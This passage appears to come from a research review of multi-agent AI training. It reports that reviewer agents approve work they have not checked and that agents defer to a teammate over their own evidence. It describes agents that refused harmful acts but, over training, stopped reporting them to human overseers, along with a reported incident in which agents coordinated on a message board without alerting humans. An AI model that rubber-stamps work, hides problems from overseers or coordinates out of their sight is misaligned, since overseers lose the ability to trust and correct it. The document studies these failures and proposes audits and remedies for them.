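None of these papers measures how often reviewing agents approve work they haven't examined. *Avalon-M1* comes closest, since it reports that reviewers and testers rose from 13 to 26 percent of the workers that orchestrators hired during training. Zarov and colleagues had another language model count reviews, which they defined as messages that evaluated a teammate's work and gave a verdict. Under that definition, a confident approval can count as a review even if the agent checked nothing.

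Some of the reviews clearly involved real work. In a task to design an optical component, a verifier recalculated all 30 test cases and found that a teammate's design failed every optical requirement. The teammate then found a bug in its own program. In a task involving a financial report, an editor checked a draft against the team's notes and found that earnings of 15.5 pence per share should have been 10.5 pence. Zarov and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate useful reviews, so we can't infer from them how common such reviews were.

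In one *MASBench* case, an agent trusted a teammate over its own evidence. The agent was at a warehouse with a load of sand and could see that the warehouse had no room for it, but a teammate had earlier reported that there was space. The agent put the conflict down to a delay in its display and tried to deposit the sand anyway, "trusting the team's verified report", but the attempt failed. A reviewer with this habit might run a test, see it fail and still approve the code because the programmer had vouched for it.

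Auditors can test for this by planting mistakes and recording which reviewers catch them. If a reviewer would normally catch half of all mistakes, the chance that it misses five planted ones in a row is about 3 percent. Without planted mistakes, an auditor would need about 100 releases to find five, given the natural fault rate of 5 percent. Each reviewer should take the test alone, because a pair can pass even if only one of them works. The auditor should also compare which mistakes the reviewers miss. Two diligent reviewers with the same weights may overlook the same bugs, in which case the second adds little protection.

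### Refusing to do harm without telling anyone

An agent can also fail to report a problem to the people in charge. Zarov and colleagues tested ten versions of Avalon-M1 from different points in training on scenarios that reconstruct the July 2026 incident, in which isolated OpenAI agents organised themselves over an improvised message board and none alerted a human. Each version ran each scenario 30 times.

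In the first scenario, eight agents could take control from a human committee or raise concerns with an inspector. In the second, engineers had to decide whether to sign a doctored safety report for a product that could catch fire, and could inform a regulator. In the third, planted teammates urged agents to tamper with a simulated model-hosting service to get credit for a task they couldn't solve, and the agents could alert the team running the evaluation.

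| Scenario | Harmful act | Reported at update 50 | Lowest level | Reported at update 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control from humans | Never happened | 100% of runs | At most 7% | At most 7% |
| Signing a false safety report | At least 99% of engineers refused | 68% of engineers | 36–38% | 53% |
| Joining a cyberattack | Never happened | 77% of runs | 0% | 0% |

The agents almost always refused the harmful acts throughout training, but they reported them to humans less often over time, and reporting stayed low in two of the three scenarios. In the takeover scenario, reporting had collapsed by update 100. In the cyberattack scenario, it fell to 20 percent of runs by update 100, stayed between 0 and 3 percent from update 150, and was zero from update 186. Reports of the false safety document recovered to 68 percent at update 190 before falling again, and the difference between updates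 50 and 200 wasn't statistically significant.

The agents had mostly noticed that they could report. Until update 180, at least one agent considered alerting the evaluation team in 97 to 100 percent of the cyberattack runs, but this fell to 70 percent at update 200. The planted teammates ran on a newer version of the model from update 186, so the last few results are harder to compare with the earlier ones, but reporting had almost disappeared by then.

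Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded agents for telling anyone outside the team, but they acknowledge that their experiments don't isolate the cause. Avalon-M1 trained under a deadline and was scored on completed work, so training favored spending time on the task. However, reporting the false safety document also earned nothing, and it was back at its original level by update 190. A lack of reward can't be the whole explanation unless something else differed between the scenarios.

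Another possibility is diffusion of responsibility, which Darley and Latané described in 1968 in research on bystanders. Each agent may leave the report to someone else, like the two reviewers who each trusted the other to read the code. But the takeover scenario also had eight agents at update 50, when every run produced a report. Group size alone therefore can't explain the decline, though training might have made agents more inclined to wait for one another. That inclination would have to be very strong. If each of the eight agents independently reported with a probability of one in eight, about 66 percent of runs would still include a report. For that share to fall to 7 percent, each agent's probability would have to be below 1 percent.

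A separate test produced behaviour that looks more like diffusion of responsibility. Eight agents formed a simulated crew with too little air, and two had to leave for the rest to survive. At update 200, the crew drew lots in two of the 30 runs, but most of those drawn declined to go and nobody volunteered. One of those drawn offered to go "if the group thinks I should" and was still aboard when the air ran out. Leaving meant certain death in the story, so the agents also had a private reason to wait, whereas reporting to an inspector carried no comparable penalty.

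On this evidence, the missing reward seems a somewhat better explanation than diffusion, because it explains why behavior changed during training while the group stayed the same size. Zarov and colleagues also cite earlier research in which single agents blew the whistle less often when their tasks were more complex or they had other options, so a decline doesn't require a group. A direct test would run the same versions of the model alone in each scenario. If a lone agent from update 200 still reported to humans, teammates would be the more likely cause of the decline.

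Zarov and colleagues plan to try rewarding agents for reporting problems to people outside the team. They would also need to penalize false alarms, or agents could earn rewards by reporting everything. If a justified report earns 1 point and a false alarm loses a quarter of a point, an agent gains on average by reporting whenever it thinks the chance of a real problem is above 20 percent. The reward should also go to each agent that reports, since a reward shared by the whole team would let seven agents stay silent and benefit from the eighth agent's report.
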